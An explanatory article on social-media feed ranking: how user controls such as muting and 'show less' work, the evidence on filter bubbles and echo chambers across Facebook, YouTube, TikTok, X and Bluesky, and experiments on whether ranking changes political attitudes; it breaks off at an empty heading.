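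What a control does depends on where in the ranking process it takes effect. X removes posts containing a muted word before scoring, so they cannot appear however highly they would have scored. Meta says that Facebook combines users' instructions with its existing signals. Other signals can outweigh an instruction that is part of the score, and its effect can also fade. Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022) described "Show more" as a temporary increase in a post's ranking score. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*, reports that Facebook now gives an added interest extra weight only for a limited period.

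Suppose a video needs a score of 0.15 to be shown, and videos about brain tumours score 0.25 for the woman on the bus because she watched one to the end. She asks the platform to stop showing them. The platform subtracts 0.30 from their score and halves this penalty every week.

| | Penalty | Score if she watches nothing similar | Score if she watches one more |
|---|---|---|---|
| When she asks | 0.30 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
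| After one week | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| After two weeks | 0.075 | 0.175 | 0.275 |

The videos return in the second week even if she does nothing. If a friend sends her one and watching it raises the prediction from 0.25 to 0.35, they return within a week. She would probably conclude that the platform had ignored her. These numbers are invented, but any system will behave roughly like this if it weighs an instruction against many other signals and lets its effect fade over time.

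Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, said that if users engage with a lot of the posts they request through Dear Algo, this should teach the main algorithm to keep showing them. A request for three days of basketball can therefore change the feed for much longer if the user engages with the posts.

Always following a user's instructions can fail. The woman could ask for documentaries and then skip every one, as she skipped the film about the Aral Sea. If the platform kept following her request, her feed would fill with things she doesn't watch. The case for following instructions is stronger when she asks to remove something. If she asks for more of a topic by mistake, she will notice and can scroll past it. If the platform overrides a removal, she sees what she asked not to see, and the platform then treats her frightened attention as evidence that it was right.

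A strict filter can hide posts the user would want to see, because software that mistakes skiing for snowboarding will also misjudge posts about illness. It might hide a friend's announcement that their tests came back clear. To address this, Trattner would let users see and correct how the platform has interpreted a request, and would not apply the filter to followed accounts or search. A pause or removal would last for its stated period unless the user changed it, but a "show less" request could still adapt to the user's behaviour.

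Resetting recommendations doesn't solve the problem either. Instagram lets users do this, but it then learns from their behaviour as before. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors, which aren't binding, recommend complete and permanent resets and feedback with lasting effects. A law passed in Minnesota would limit ranking that ignores users' stated preferences, according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?*. Such rules can be enforced only if somebody checks whether topics have come back weeks after users excluded them.

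### Ranking by values people choose

Topics are a crude way to describe what a user wants to see. Someone who avoids posts about bicycles might be happy to read them if people weren't so unpleasant about the subject. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* tests a control based on Schwartz's list of 19 values, such as caring, tradition and power. A language model scores each post from 0 to 6 on every value. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the software multiplies each of a post's scores by the matching weight and adds up the results.

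Suppose the model gives the puppy photo 2 for caring and 5 for pleasure, and the bicycle post 4 for lawfulness and 3 for power. The woman sets caring to 1 and power to −0.5, and leaves everything else at zero. The puppy photo scores 2 and the bicycle post −1.5, regardless of how likely she is to reply to either.

The researchers ran two experiments to see whether people could recognise the result. In the first, in March 2025, 141 American X users filled in a questionnaire about their values, then saw two versions of their own feed side by side, each with 20 posts from a pool of about 270. One was in X's order and the other was ranked by one of the participant's top values. When asked which feed had more of that value, participants chose correctly 76.1% of the time. That rate is consistent with participants being able to tell in about half the trials and guessing at random in the rest.

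Caring was easy to recognise, at 89.7%. The rate for stimulation, meaning excitement and novelty, was 66.7%, which wasn't clearly better than chance with so few trials. The researchers suggest that X's ranking already favours values of this kind, so ranking by them changes the feed less. Pleasure and stimulation were the strongest of the 19 values in participants' ordinary feeds.

In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Depending on their group, they could move up to one, two, three, four, five or all 19. People who moved one slider later picked out their own feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who moved more. On the same assumption about guessing, those who moved more could recognise their feed in just under a quarter of trials. The planned analysis found no significant decline with each additional slider. The drop after the first slider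 came from an exploratory comparison, so it needs to be replicated.

These results show that the sliders changed the feeds in ways people could often see, which no one has shown for most platform controls. They don't show that people liked the new feeds better after a week, or were better off. Participants only reordered posts that X's engagement ranking had already picked.

The 47 people who could move all 19 sliders tended to favour the values they held themselves, but the average correlation was only 0.39. Some of the mismatch may be noise, and some may be sensible, because a person can care about security and not want to read about burglaries. A platform that set the weights from a personality questionnaire would miss this. Leaving all the weights to the user also has a drawback, because some of these participants found the choice overwhelming.

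### MySky

MySky, the Bluesky feed that shows users its whole pipeline, offers fewer sliders but covers more of the process. The panel DiResta and Kramer show starts with the sources of posts. In their example, 30% come from followed accounts, 20% from posts those accounts liked, 25% from authors and topics the user has liked before, and 25% from popular posts. The shares must add up to 100%, so raising one lowers the others. Separate ranking sliders for engaging posts, constructive posts and politics come next, followed by penalties for repeated authors and topics.

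If the woman used MySky, she could cut the share of popular posts to zero, and the stranger's views on bicycles would reach her only through one of the other sources. She could also turn down "engaging" so that her habit of replying counted for less. X's users can't do either to their ranked feed. She would also understand the effect of her choices better, since the panel shows the steps in the order the software runs them.

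She would still be relying on a model to identify constructive posts, and she can turn its influence up or down without knowing how it treats a blunt but accurate post. DiResta helped to build MySky, so her account is not an independent test. Its users also chose a feed with a settings panel, whereas most people on the large platforms may never open one and would get the default ranking.

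## Filter bubbles and echo chambers: definitions and evidence on what people see

People who stay with the default ranking can't easily find out what it passed over. The best-known fear about this comes from Eli Pariser, an American activist who published *The Filter Bubble* in 2011. *Cause for Concern*, an extract from the book in Outlook Business, explains that websites predict what each person will want next, and that together these predictions "create a unique universe of information for each of us", which he called a filter bubble. He thought it differed from older media because each person is alone in the bubble, can't see it and didn't choose to enter it. Someone who turns on Fox News, by contrast, knows roughly what filter she is getting. The book's description on Goodreads adds the claim most people remember, that we would mainly receive news that "is pleasant, familiar and confirms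 our beliefs".

This is really several claims, and some could be true while others are false:

- Feeds differ from person to person.
- Each person's feed is narrower than it would be without personalisation.
- The narrowing is political, so what goes missing is mostly views the person disagrees with.
- The person didn't choose the narrowing.

Nobody disputes that people's feeds differ, but the difference alone proves little. Pariser described a friend who got mostly investment news about the oil company BP, yet two people can get different news and both be well informed. Testing the other claims means comparing a person's feed with the one they would otherwise have had, which nobody can observe. Researchers have to choose a substitute, called a baseline, and much of their disagreement comes from choosing different ones.

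### Missing voices and distrusted voices

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, distinguishes two problems that people often confuse. An epistemic bubble is a network of sources that leaves out relevant voices, even if nobody intends it to. Nguyen imagines someone whose friends are all intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics. She hears about every new opera but may miss the news that her country is sliding into fascism. A filter bubble is an epistemic bubble caused by personalised selection.

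Bubbles can also make people overconfident. If ten acquaintances all praise the paleo diet, their agreement should count for much less if someone chose them for liking the diet, because it was guaranteed. The same applies when software chooses whose opinions a person sees, but that person may not know it has done so and may treat each opinion as separate evidence.

An echo chamber is a community whose members trust one another far more than they trust outsiders, because the beliefs they share include reasons to distrust outsiders. Nguyen draws on research by Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella about Rush Limbaugh, an American radio host who constantly attacked the mainstream media. A devoted listener could read a mainstream newspaper every morning and still be in the echo chamber. Hearing a missing argument can burst an epistemic bubble, but it may strengthen an echo chamber, because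 its members have already heard reasons to distrust people who make such arguments.

A rabbit hole is a series of recommendations that leads a viewer to more and more extreme material. A filter bubble need not be a rabbit hole, because a feed can stay narrow for years without becoming more extreme.

Suppose a man loves chess, and his YouTube homepage shows him almost nothing else. If he would see more variety without personalisation, he is in a filter bubble, though not a political one in Pariser's sense. How much the bubble matters depends on whether he gets his news somewhere else. He isn't in an echo chamber, because nobody has taught him to distrust the news.

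His sister subscribes to six partisan channels and watches their videos in the order they come out. She is in an epistemic bubble that she built herself, but not a filter bubble, since no ranking was involved. If the presenters spend much of their time claiming that everybody else is lying, she may be in an echo chamber too.

A man whose feed is full of infuriating posts from the other political side isn't in a filter bubble, because a bubble would leave those posts out. Ranking by engagement can produce such a feed, since people reply to posts that annoy them, although Pariser expected feeds to be pleasant. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking amplified this kind of hostility. But the man could still be in an echo chamber if he has learned to read every such post as proof that the other side can't be trusted. Counting posts from the other side can therefore rule out a filter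 bubble but not an echo chamber.

### How a feed could narrow by itself

Suppose 60% of the videos the chess fan watches are about chess and 40% are about cookery. A system gives each topic a share of his feed in proportion to the square of its share of his viewing history. The squares are 0.36 and 0.16, so chess gets 0.36/0.52, or 69%. He watches whatever appears, so his history is now 69% chess, and the system repeats the calculation with the new shares.

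| Chess videos in the feed | At the start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the square of past shares | 60% | 69% | 84% | 96% |
| In plain proportion to past shares | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Squares, but with a fifth of the feed split evenly | 60% | 65% | 72% | 80% |

If the feed uses squared proportions, cookery nearly disappears after three rounds. His tastes never changed, and his history changed only because his feed did. If the feed uses plain proportions, the mix of topics stays the same.

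Squaring represents any method that gives the leading topic a larger share of suggestions than its lead justifies. Ranking by score can easily do this. If the model predicts that he will like each chess video slightly more than each cookery video, chess may fill all of the top 20 places.

Exploration limits the effect. If the system always splits a fifth of the feed evenly between the topics, chess's share levels off at about 89%. If it splits half the feed evenly, chess's share falls slowly back towards 50%. On TikTok, Vombatkere and colleagues could trace only 30% to 50% of early videos to known interests, so such a feed may not narrow in this way. A chess fan might also get bored and start skipping the chess videos, which would lower their share. This arithmetic shows that narrowing is possible, and testing whether it happens requires data.

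### What Facebook's ranking removed

Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015), in *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, measured political narrowing among 10.1 million American users who stated their politics on their profiles. They classified news stories by the politics of the people who shared them, and called a story "cross-cutting" for a user if mainly people on the other political side shared it. They tracked the sharing and clicking of these stories over six months, starting in July 2014.

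| | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-cutting share if stories came from random users | 45% | 40% |
| Cross-cutting share of what friends posted | 24% | 35% |
| How much less likely ranking made a cross-cutting story to appear than an agreeable one | 8% | 5% |
| How much less likely users were to click on it | 6% | 17% |

Liberals' choice of friends had already cut the cross-cutting share from 45% to 24%, and the ranking would have reduced it further, to about 22.5%. Bakshy and colleagues concluded that people's choices limited what they saw more than the ranking did. If choice means clicking, this was true only of conservatives, because ranking had a slightly larger effect than clicking among liberals. Choice and ranking are also hard to separate, because Facebook ranked posts partly by what people had clicked on before.

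The researchers worked for Facebook, and the people they studied, who stated their politics on their profiles, may be unusual. These figures are hard to apply today mainly because they describe a feed of friends' posts. In a feed of strangers' videos, the software makes the selection that friends used to make, so its effect could be much larger than 5% or 8%.

### YouTube compared with two baselines

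In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues used 100,000 scripted accounts, often called sock puppets, to record what YouTube recommended after different viewing histories. Each account first watched 30 seconds of each of 100 videos from one of five political groups, from very left to very right. The first video on the homepage was then right-leaning 82% of the time for very-right accounts and left-leaning 77% of the time for very-left accounts.

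Whether 82% counts as narrowing depends on the baseline. These accounts had watched only very-right videos, so YouTube offered them more variety than they had chosen. But their homepages were much narrower than those of accounts that had watched centrist videos, which got a right-leaning first recommendation only 44% of the time.

To look for rabbit holes, the researchers had each account follow YouTube's "up next" recommendations for 20 videos. They scored videos from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right). The average score of the very-right videos that very-right accounts watched rose only from 0.77 to 0.79, and the change on the left was nearly as small. However, the share of recommendations from channels that earlier researchers had listed as extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth. About 36% of accounts received at least one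 such recommendation. This share is much higher than the percentages at each step because the chances accumulate, so a 2% chance at each of 20 steps gives about a one in three chance overall.

Scripted accounts follow every recommendation, whereas people choose which ones to watch. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024), therefore started from the viewing histories of 125 Americans. For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos from that person's history, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then continued with the next 60 videos the person had actually watched. The other three followed simple rules instead, such as always taking the top video in the sidebar, the list of suggestions beside the video.

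The bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan material on average than the bots that copied the real person. The gap was small for centrist viewers and widest for those who watched the most far-right videos, and it stayed constant during the session. On this evidence, heavy partisan viewers don't simply follow the top recommendation.

The researchers attribute the gap to users' own preferences, but the real users could see YouTube's recommendations when they chose what to watch. Their histories therefore don't show what they would have watched without personalised recommendations. Thirty suggestions can be moderate on average and still include the two far-right videos a partisan wants. The experiment shows that following recommendations blindly has a moderating effect, but it doesn't show that recommendations had no influence on the real users' choices.

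The findings about heavy viewers also look less contradictory given that the studies used different baselines. Haroon and colleagues found that very-right accounts met more problematic channels than other accounts did. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that recommendations had a stronger moderating effect on far-right viewers than on centrist ones. Both can be true if far-right viewers get more far-right recommendations than other people do, but fewer than they would pick for themselves.

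### How long an old interest lingers

Hosseinmardi and colleagues tested whether feeds trap people by continuing to recommend the same kind of videos after someone changes what they watch. Their bots watched 30 or 120 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a moderate viewer's. After about 30 moderate videos, the sidebar looked like a moderate viewer's, however long the far-right history was. This would take about two hours of viewing, since the researchers estimated that the videos averaged just under four minutes. The homepage changed more slowly, especially after a long far-right history, and still showed a few far-right videos after 90 moderate ones.

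Results for conspiracy theories were less consistent. In *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube*, Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues (2021) had bots watch 40 popular videos promoting a theory, then 40 debunking it. Watching the debunking videos generally reduced the misinformation YouTube offered, but the effect varied by topic, and in some cases no bubble had formed beforehand. The researchers also compared their results with a similar audit from 2019 and found that misinformation about the moon landing had declined but misinformation about vaccines had got worse, although YouTube had promised improvements on all topics.

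Bots that switch from one type of video to another stick to the new type more consistently than most people do. Someone who wants fewer chess recommendations will probably watch a few other videos and then click on a good endgame, which can lead the system to keep recommending chess.

### TikTok

YouTube viewers usually pick their next video from a list, but TikTok picks it for them. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (*TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, 2025) call these direct and indirect agency. They argue that TikTok's software therefore has a far more central role than YouTube's in what people watch.

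Researchers set up scripted TikTok accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia. The partisan accounts watched up to 400 Democratic or Republican videos, then spent six days watching whatever TikTok recommended. The researchers compared matched accounts across 323 runs. Republican accounts received about 11.8% more videos that matched their own party than Democratic accounts did, while Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more videos that matched the opposing party than Republican accounts did. Videos attacking a party accounted for most of the difference, and likes, views and follower counts didn't explain it.

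The Republican accounts' feeds were more like filter bubbles, while the Democratic accounts saw more of what their opponents thought of them. TikTok's recommendations were therefore skewed between the parties, which is a different problem from enclosing each side in its own views. The results cover only videos with English transcripts, which made up less than a quarter of the distinct videos recommended, though the researchers found a similar partisan mix in a sample of the rest.

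A later audit, *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), reports a pilot experiment in which passively watching partisan election videos did not produce meaningful political personalisation. The researchers then had their accounts search for partisan channels and visit their pages. The results may differ from the earlier audit's because TikTok has changed since 2024, or because the later accounts used TikTok's website and followed a different routine. Either way, watching a few political videos may not be enough to turn a TikTok feed political.

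### When a language model orders the list

Language models can match videos to a person's viewing history by what is said in them, which could make a feed more useful or narrower. Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, using 9,848 short viewing sessions from 97 real YouTube users. Each session contained ten videos the person had watched in a row and the 30 that YouTube suggested next. The researchers gave three language models summaries of these videos and asked the models to reorder the suggestions to fit the person's history.

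The researchers focused on people who watched right-leaning videos. They measured the effect by how often a video that shared the person's political lean ranked above one that didn't. A random order would score 0.50.

| | YouTube's order | Language models told only to personalise |
|---|---|---|
| How often an agreeable video ranked above another | 0.50 | 0.59 to 0.71 |
| How often a conspiratorial or extreme video ranked above another | 0.48 | 0.50 to 0.62 |

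The models also put a narrower range of political views near the top. Two of the three moved conspiratorial and extreme videos up. The third, GPT-5.6 Sol, had no clear effect on them, and the researchers couldn't determine why. A simpler program that sorted videos by how similar their wording was to the person's history also narrowed the list. Neither method used clicks or watch time to order the videos, so a system can create a filter bubble by matching videos closely to someone's history, without trying to increase engagement.

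When the researchers also asked for a wider range of views and less conspiratorial material, the score for conspiratorial and extreme videos fell sharply, to between 0.24 and 0.43. The new order was less relevant to people's histories than the fully personalised one, but at least as relevant as YouTube's own.

YouTube's score of 0.50 describes only the order of 30 videos that YouTube had already chosen for that person, so it doesn't show that the suggestions were politically balanced. If 25 of the 30 lean right and YouTube shuffles the list, the score is still 0.50, even though the person sees hardly anything from the left.

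### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. *Modeling the Movement of Beliefs* (2025) notes that researchers have defined bubbles and echo chambers in so many ways that their findings sometimes can't be compared. In their summary for Facebook, *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook*, Bakshy, Adamic and Messing (2015) described a filter bubble as showing "only ideologically appealing content". By that definition, someone who sees even one opposing story a week isn't in a filter bubble. Pariser had a more demanding standard in mind. The Marginalian (2011) quotes him as saying that an editor's main purpose is to extend what people know and are interested in. A feed could fail that test by leaving someone's range of news unchanged.

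The year also matters because YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019. It said this had cut the time people spent on borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50% to 70%. Stories of people falling down rabbit holes before then may be accurate, and later experiments can't refute them because no one can rerun the old system. Country and method may also matter. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes an audit of nine political topics in Germany, in which YouTube's recommendations moved towards popular, mainstream videos rather than radical ones. The audit used bots that picked recommendations at random, so it shows where the recommendations lead but not which ones a committed partisan would choose.

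Averages can hide large effects on a small group of users. In the viewing histories that Hosseinmardi and colleagues sampled, about 66% were almost entirely centrist and only 1.12% were mostly far-right. If a change in ranking made the feeds of 1% of users 20 percentage points more one-sided and didn't affect anyone else's, the average would rise by only 0.2 points, and most studies would not detect it. Yet 1% of YouTube's roughly 250 million American users is about 2.5 million people. The average result is useful to someone asking about a typical viewer, but of little use to someone asking about a man who already watches far-right videos every night.

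### Whether people chose what is missing

A chess fan's feed may contain no news because he doesn't want any, or because he once watched a lot of chess. Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024), in *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, call this kind of narrowing interest bias. They think it deserves more attention because most people use these platforms for entertainment, not politics.

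In a month-long experiment, 2,142 frequent YouTube users installed a browser extension. For some participants, it played videos from reliable, politically balanced news channels in the background for two weeks, so that YouTube would record an interest in news. YouTube then recommended more news to these people, and they watched more of it, even after the extension stopped. Their recommendations and viewing also became less one-sided, especially among conservatives. Other participants saw a banner about the benefits of following the news, which had no observable effect on what they watched.

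People's recommendations affected their later viewing more than their viewing affected their later recommendations, so people missed at least some of the news because YouTube hadn't offered it. This can be true even if committed partisans mostly get what they look for. The sister with six partisan channels will find them whatever the sidebar contains, but her brother, who has no strong feelings about the news, will watch some if it appears between chess videos.

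His watching it doesn't prove that he wanted it, just as the woman's watching the brain tumour video didn't prove that she wanted that. But it does make it harder to say that he had chosen to go without it.

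## Whether feed ranking changes attitudes

YouTube users whose browser extension played news in the background went on to watch more news, and a less one-sided mix of it. But researchers detected no effect on their attitudes, as Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*.

One reason is that politics takes up little of most feeds. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports that political posts made up 6.9% of what the median American Facebook user saw in the summer of 2020. About 55% of those posts came from sources that shared the user's politics, or about four in every 100 posts of any kind. If a new ranking removed a third of everything from like-minded sources, this user would lose little more than one political post in every 100.

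People also have political opinions before they read a post. Someone who has voted the same way for twenty years has heard most of the arguments, and her parents, colleagues and television also influence her. She may dismiss a post because she distrusts its author, as members of an echo chamber do. If some readers move towards a post's view and others move away from it, the average opinion may not change.

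"Attitude" also covers several things, and a feed could change one without changing the others. Some experiments measure opinions on issues, such as immigration or the minimum wage. Many measure affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. Researchers usually measure warmth with a "feeling thermometer" from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 (warm). A few experiments also measure what people believe about others, such as how hostile they think their network is.

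### Turning off parts of Facebook's ranking

Meta and academics ran experiments on consenting Facebook and Instagram users in the months around the 2020 US presidential election. The lead academics had the final say on the analysis, and Meta couldn't block publication.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*) moved users from the ranked feed to a chronological one for three months. They spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends. Their political knowledge, affective polarisation and distance from each other on issues did not change significantly.

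A chronological feed changes several things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. Seeing more politics could increase polarisation while seeing less abuse reduces it. The comparison group's feed was also unusual for part of the experiment, because Facebook temporarily changed its ranking after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that this change reduced the misinformation users saw. If Facebook's ordinary ranking polarises people more than the emergency version did, the experiment would have missed some of that effect.

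In an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users, Nyhan and colleagues made a narrower change. For three months, they ranked content from friends, pages and groups that shared a user's politics lower in the treatment group's feeds. Like-minded sources supplied 36.2% of what the treatment group saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. Posts from the other side increased only modestly, because most of the replacements came from sources with no clear leaning. The treatment group reacted to the remaining like-minded posts at a higher rate than the control group did.

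The researchers measured eight attitudes, including affective polarisation, extremity of views and belief in false claims, and none changed detectably. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. This is good evidence that partly opening up a one-sided feed for three months does little to moderate people's views. But it doesn't show what would happen if a feed became more one-sided, which the researchers avoided testing for ethical reasons.

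### A copy of YouTube with slanted suggestions

Liu and colleagues made suggestions more one-sided on a website they built to resemble YouTube. They ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In three of them, participants watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each next video from four suggestions, up to five videos in total. One version of the site suggested two videos from each side of the issue, while the other suggested three that agreed with the previous video and one that didn't.

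The slanted version changed what people watched. Conservatives chose liberal videos 12 percentage points less often than on the balanced version, and liberals chose them 6 points more often. But their opinions hardly moved. The researchers scored opinions on each issue from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and had enough participants to reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. Slanted suggestions had a clear effect in only one experiment, where they moved conservatives by 0.03 and moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05.

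The two versions weren't very different, though. Someone choosing videos at random would have watched only about half a video more from the opening video's side on the slanted version. Sessions averaged 23 minutes, and the suggestions weren't based on participants' viewing histories.

In the fourth experiment, participants watched a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage instead of choosing their own. The series either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme, as in a rabbit hole. The escalation made no detectable difference. Moderates who watched conservative videos ended up somewhat more conservative than those who watched liberal ones, so the videos could persuade people. The researchers stress that they can't rule out effects from years of viewing, or on a small group of susceptible people.

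### Switching X's ranking on and off

The people in Meta's experiments were already using ranked feeds, most of them presumably for years. If ranking had already changed their opinions, three months without it might not reverse the change. To find out how ranking affects people who are new to it, researchers need to study users who have been avoiding it.

Gauthier and colleagues found such people on X, which let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. Of the 4,965 active American users in their 2023 experiment, 24% had been using the chronological feed. The researchers assigned everyone at random to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it. They could then compare people who switched with people who had started on the same feed and kept it.

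Switching to the ranked feed made people's opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. The share who called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable rose from about 20% to 25%. People also gave more priority to issues such as immigration and crime, and were 7 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Republicans and independents seemed to account for the change, though the sample was too small to be sure.

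Switching to the chronological feed had no significant effect on these opinions. About three times as many people took part in this comparison, so an equally large shift in the other direction would have been easy to see. Neither switch changed affective polarisation or which party people identified with.

A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in both feeds for several hundred participants, and a language model labelled them:

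| | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts | 46.5% | 50.2% |
| Conservative posts | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal posts | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Posts by political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Posts by news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Posts by entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Average likes per post | 2,781 | 13,212 |

The ranked feed contained less than half as much content from news organisations as the unranked feed, and more from activists and entertainers. Liberal posts outnumbered conservative ones in both feeds, as expected in a sample with more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans, but ranking added more conservative posts than liberal ones. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* suggested that more radical voices replace traditional media,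 so the direction of the effect may depend on which voices are most prominent in a given country.

#### Newly followed accounts

Two or three extra conservative posts per hundred seem too few to change anyone's mind in seven weeks. Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people started to follow also mattered. Someone who follows a political activist they found through a ranked feed can keep getting the activist's posts after switching to a chronological one.

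Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the ranked feed followed at least one conservative account at the end of the study, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. Conservative accounts would also supply a larger share of the posts in the switchers' chronological feeds, by 9 percentage points (uncertainty range about 3 to 16). This is probably a bigger change than ranking made directly. People who left the ranked feed didn't significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed, so its influence on their feeds continued after they left.

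This would explain why Meta's experiments found no effect. But the study on X compared two groups of people who had originally chosen different feeds, rather than turning ranking on and then off for the same people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more likely to have a degree and more likely to use X for news. The results held when the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could affect both which feed people choose and how they react to a new one. If so, ranking might influence people who avoid it more than the 76% who were already using it.

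The experiment also can't show that following new accounts changed people's opinions. The ranked feed could have caused both changes separately.

These data are from July to September 2023 and predate the ranking system whose code X published in January 2026. They are evidence that a feed can shift opinions, but they can't show whether X's current feed does so, or in which direction.

### Reordering political posts

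When people switch feeds, the amounts of news, entertainment and activism they see all change. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed only the amount of hostile political content. They built a browser extension that reordered X's ranked feed as it loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as animosity towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation. Posts with at least four features counted as hostile, and these posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

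The researchers recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024. After three days with an unchanged feed, some participants spent a week with 91% less exposure to hostile posts than their control group, and others with 23% more. Compared with their control groups, participants with less exposure felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, and those with more exposure felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties.

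Oddly, adding 23% had as large an estimated effect as removing 91%. But the increase in warmth could plausibly be anything from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees, so the two effects may not really be the same size. Participants probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, because 74% said they hadn't noticed any change.

While scrolling, people who saw less hostility were also about 5 points less angry on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more were about 5 points angrier. By the final survey, the emotions people reported did not differ significantly. Likes, reposts and time on X did not change significantly either, so hostile posts may be less valuable to the company than people often assume.

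#### Five other ways to rank

A week is too short to show whether such effects last. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five ranking methods on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 election, with 9,386 participants:

- Raise posts and comments that show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Do the same, and also lower those that contain insults or moral outrage.
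- Replace political posts with ones that break stereotypes, for example by showing liberals taking a conservative position.
- Replace political posts with ones a language model expects both parties to value.
- Add news on topics that interest the user, from 95 credible outlets with a range of political views.

Together, the five methods reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's warmth towards the two parties shrank by 1.5 degrees. This figure measures something different from the 2.1 degrees in the earlier experiment, although the researchers call the two similar. The gap shrank partly because people felt less warmly towards their own party, so their warmth towards the other party must have risen by less than 1.5 degrees.

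Only two of the five methods had a statistically significant effect on their own. Adding news reduced polarisation by 0.044 SD, and ranking constructive posts higher and outrage lower reduced it by 0.042 SD. The other three estimates were also reductions. That agreement is some evidence of a real effect, but the researchers compared all five methods with the same control group, so a chance difference in that group would have shifted all five results the same way. Polarisation was also one of ten main outcomes, which makes a chance finding more likely. Support for political violence, empathy for the other side and knowledge of the news did not change significantly.

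Time spent fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by about 19 seconds on X, so X's ranking may not maximise the time people spend there. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD, mainly because of adding news and breaking stereotypes. The method that lowered outrage did not significantly worsen reported experiences, so it has the best overall record of the five.

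The extension worked only on desktop computers, but most people use social media mainly on their phones, so changing the feed on every device might have a larger effect.

### Beliefs about other people

A feed can also mislead people about what others think. Suppose 10 in every 100 posts from the accounts a woman follows express outrage, but ranking raises this to 18 in every 100 of the posts her feed shows her. She may conclude that the people she follows are angrier than they are, even if her own opinions stay the same.

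Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes an experiment on feed ranking that William Brady and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026. They used Bluesky, which lets outsiders build feeds, so they could design the ranking themselves. They randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement and another was chronological. The third reduced the influence of extreme users by ranking toxic posts and very frequent posters lower, and posts likely to lead to constructive discussion higher.

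The engagement feed had about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Its users came to see their network as more hostile towards the other party and underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts. But their posting, liking and sharing didn't differ significantly from the other groups'.

Laboratory results had suggested that behaviour might change too. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four studies with 7,295 people on a simulated platform. Engagement ranking made participants overestimate how common moralised, emotional political posts were, and this was linked to a greater intention to post such content. On Bluesky, users' perceptions changed but their posting did not change within two months.

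In the simulation, a ranking designed to bridge political divides instead led people to underestimate how common some of this content was, so a calmer feed doesn't necessarily give a more accurate picture of other people. Users of Brady's third feed judged more accurately how acceptable others found toxic posts, and after the election they enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did. Bluesky's users lean left, so the results may differ on a more politically mixed platform.

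### Hiding toxic posts

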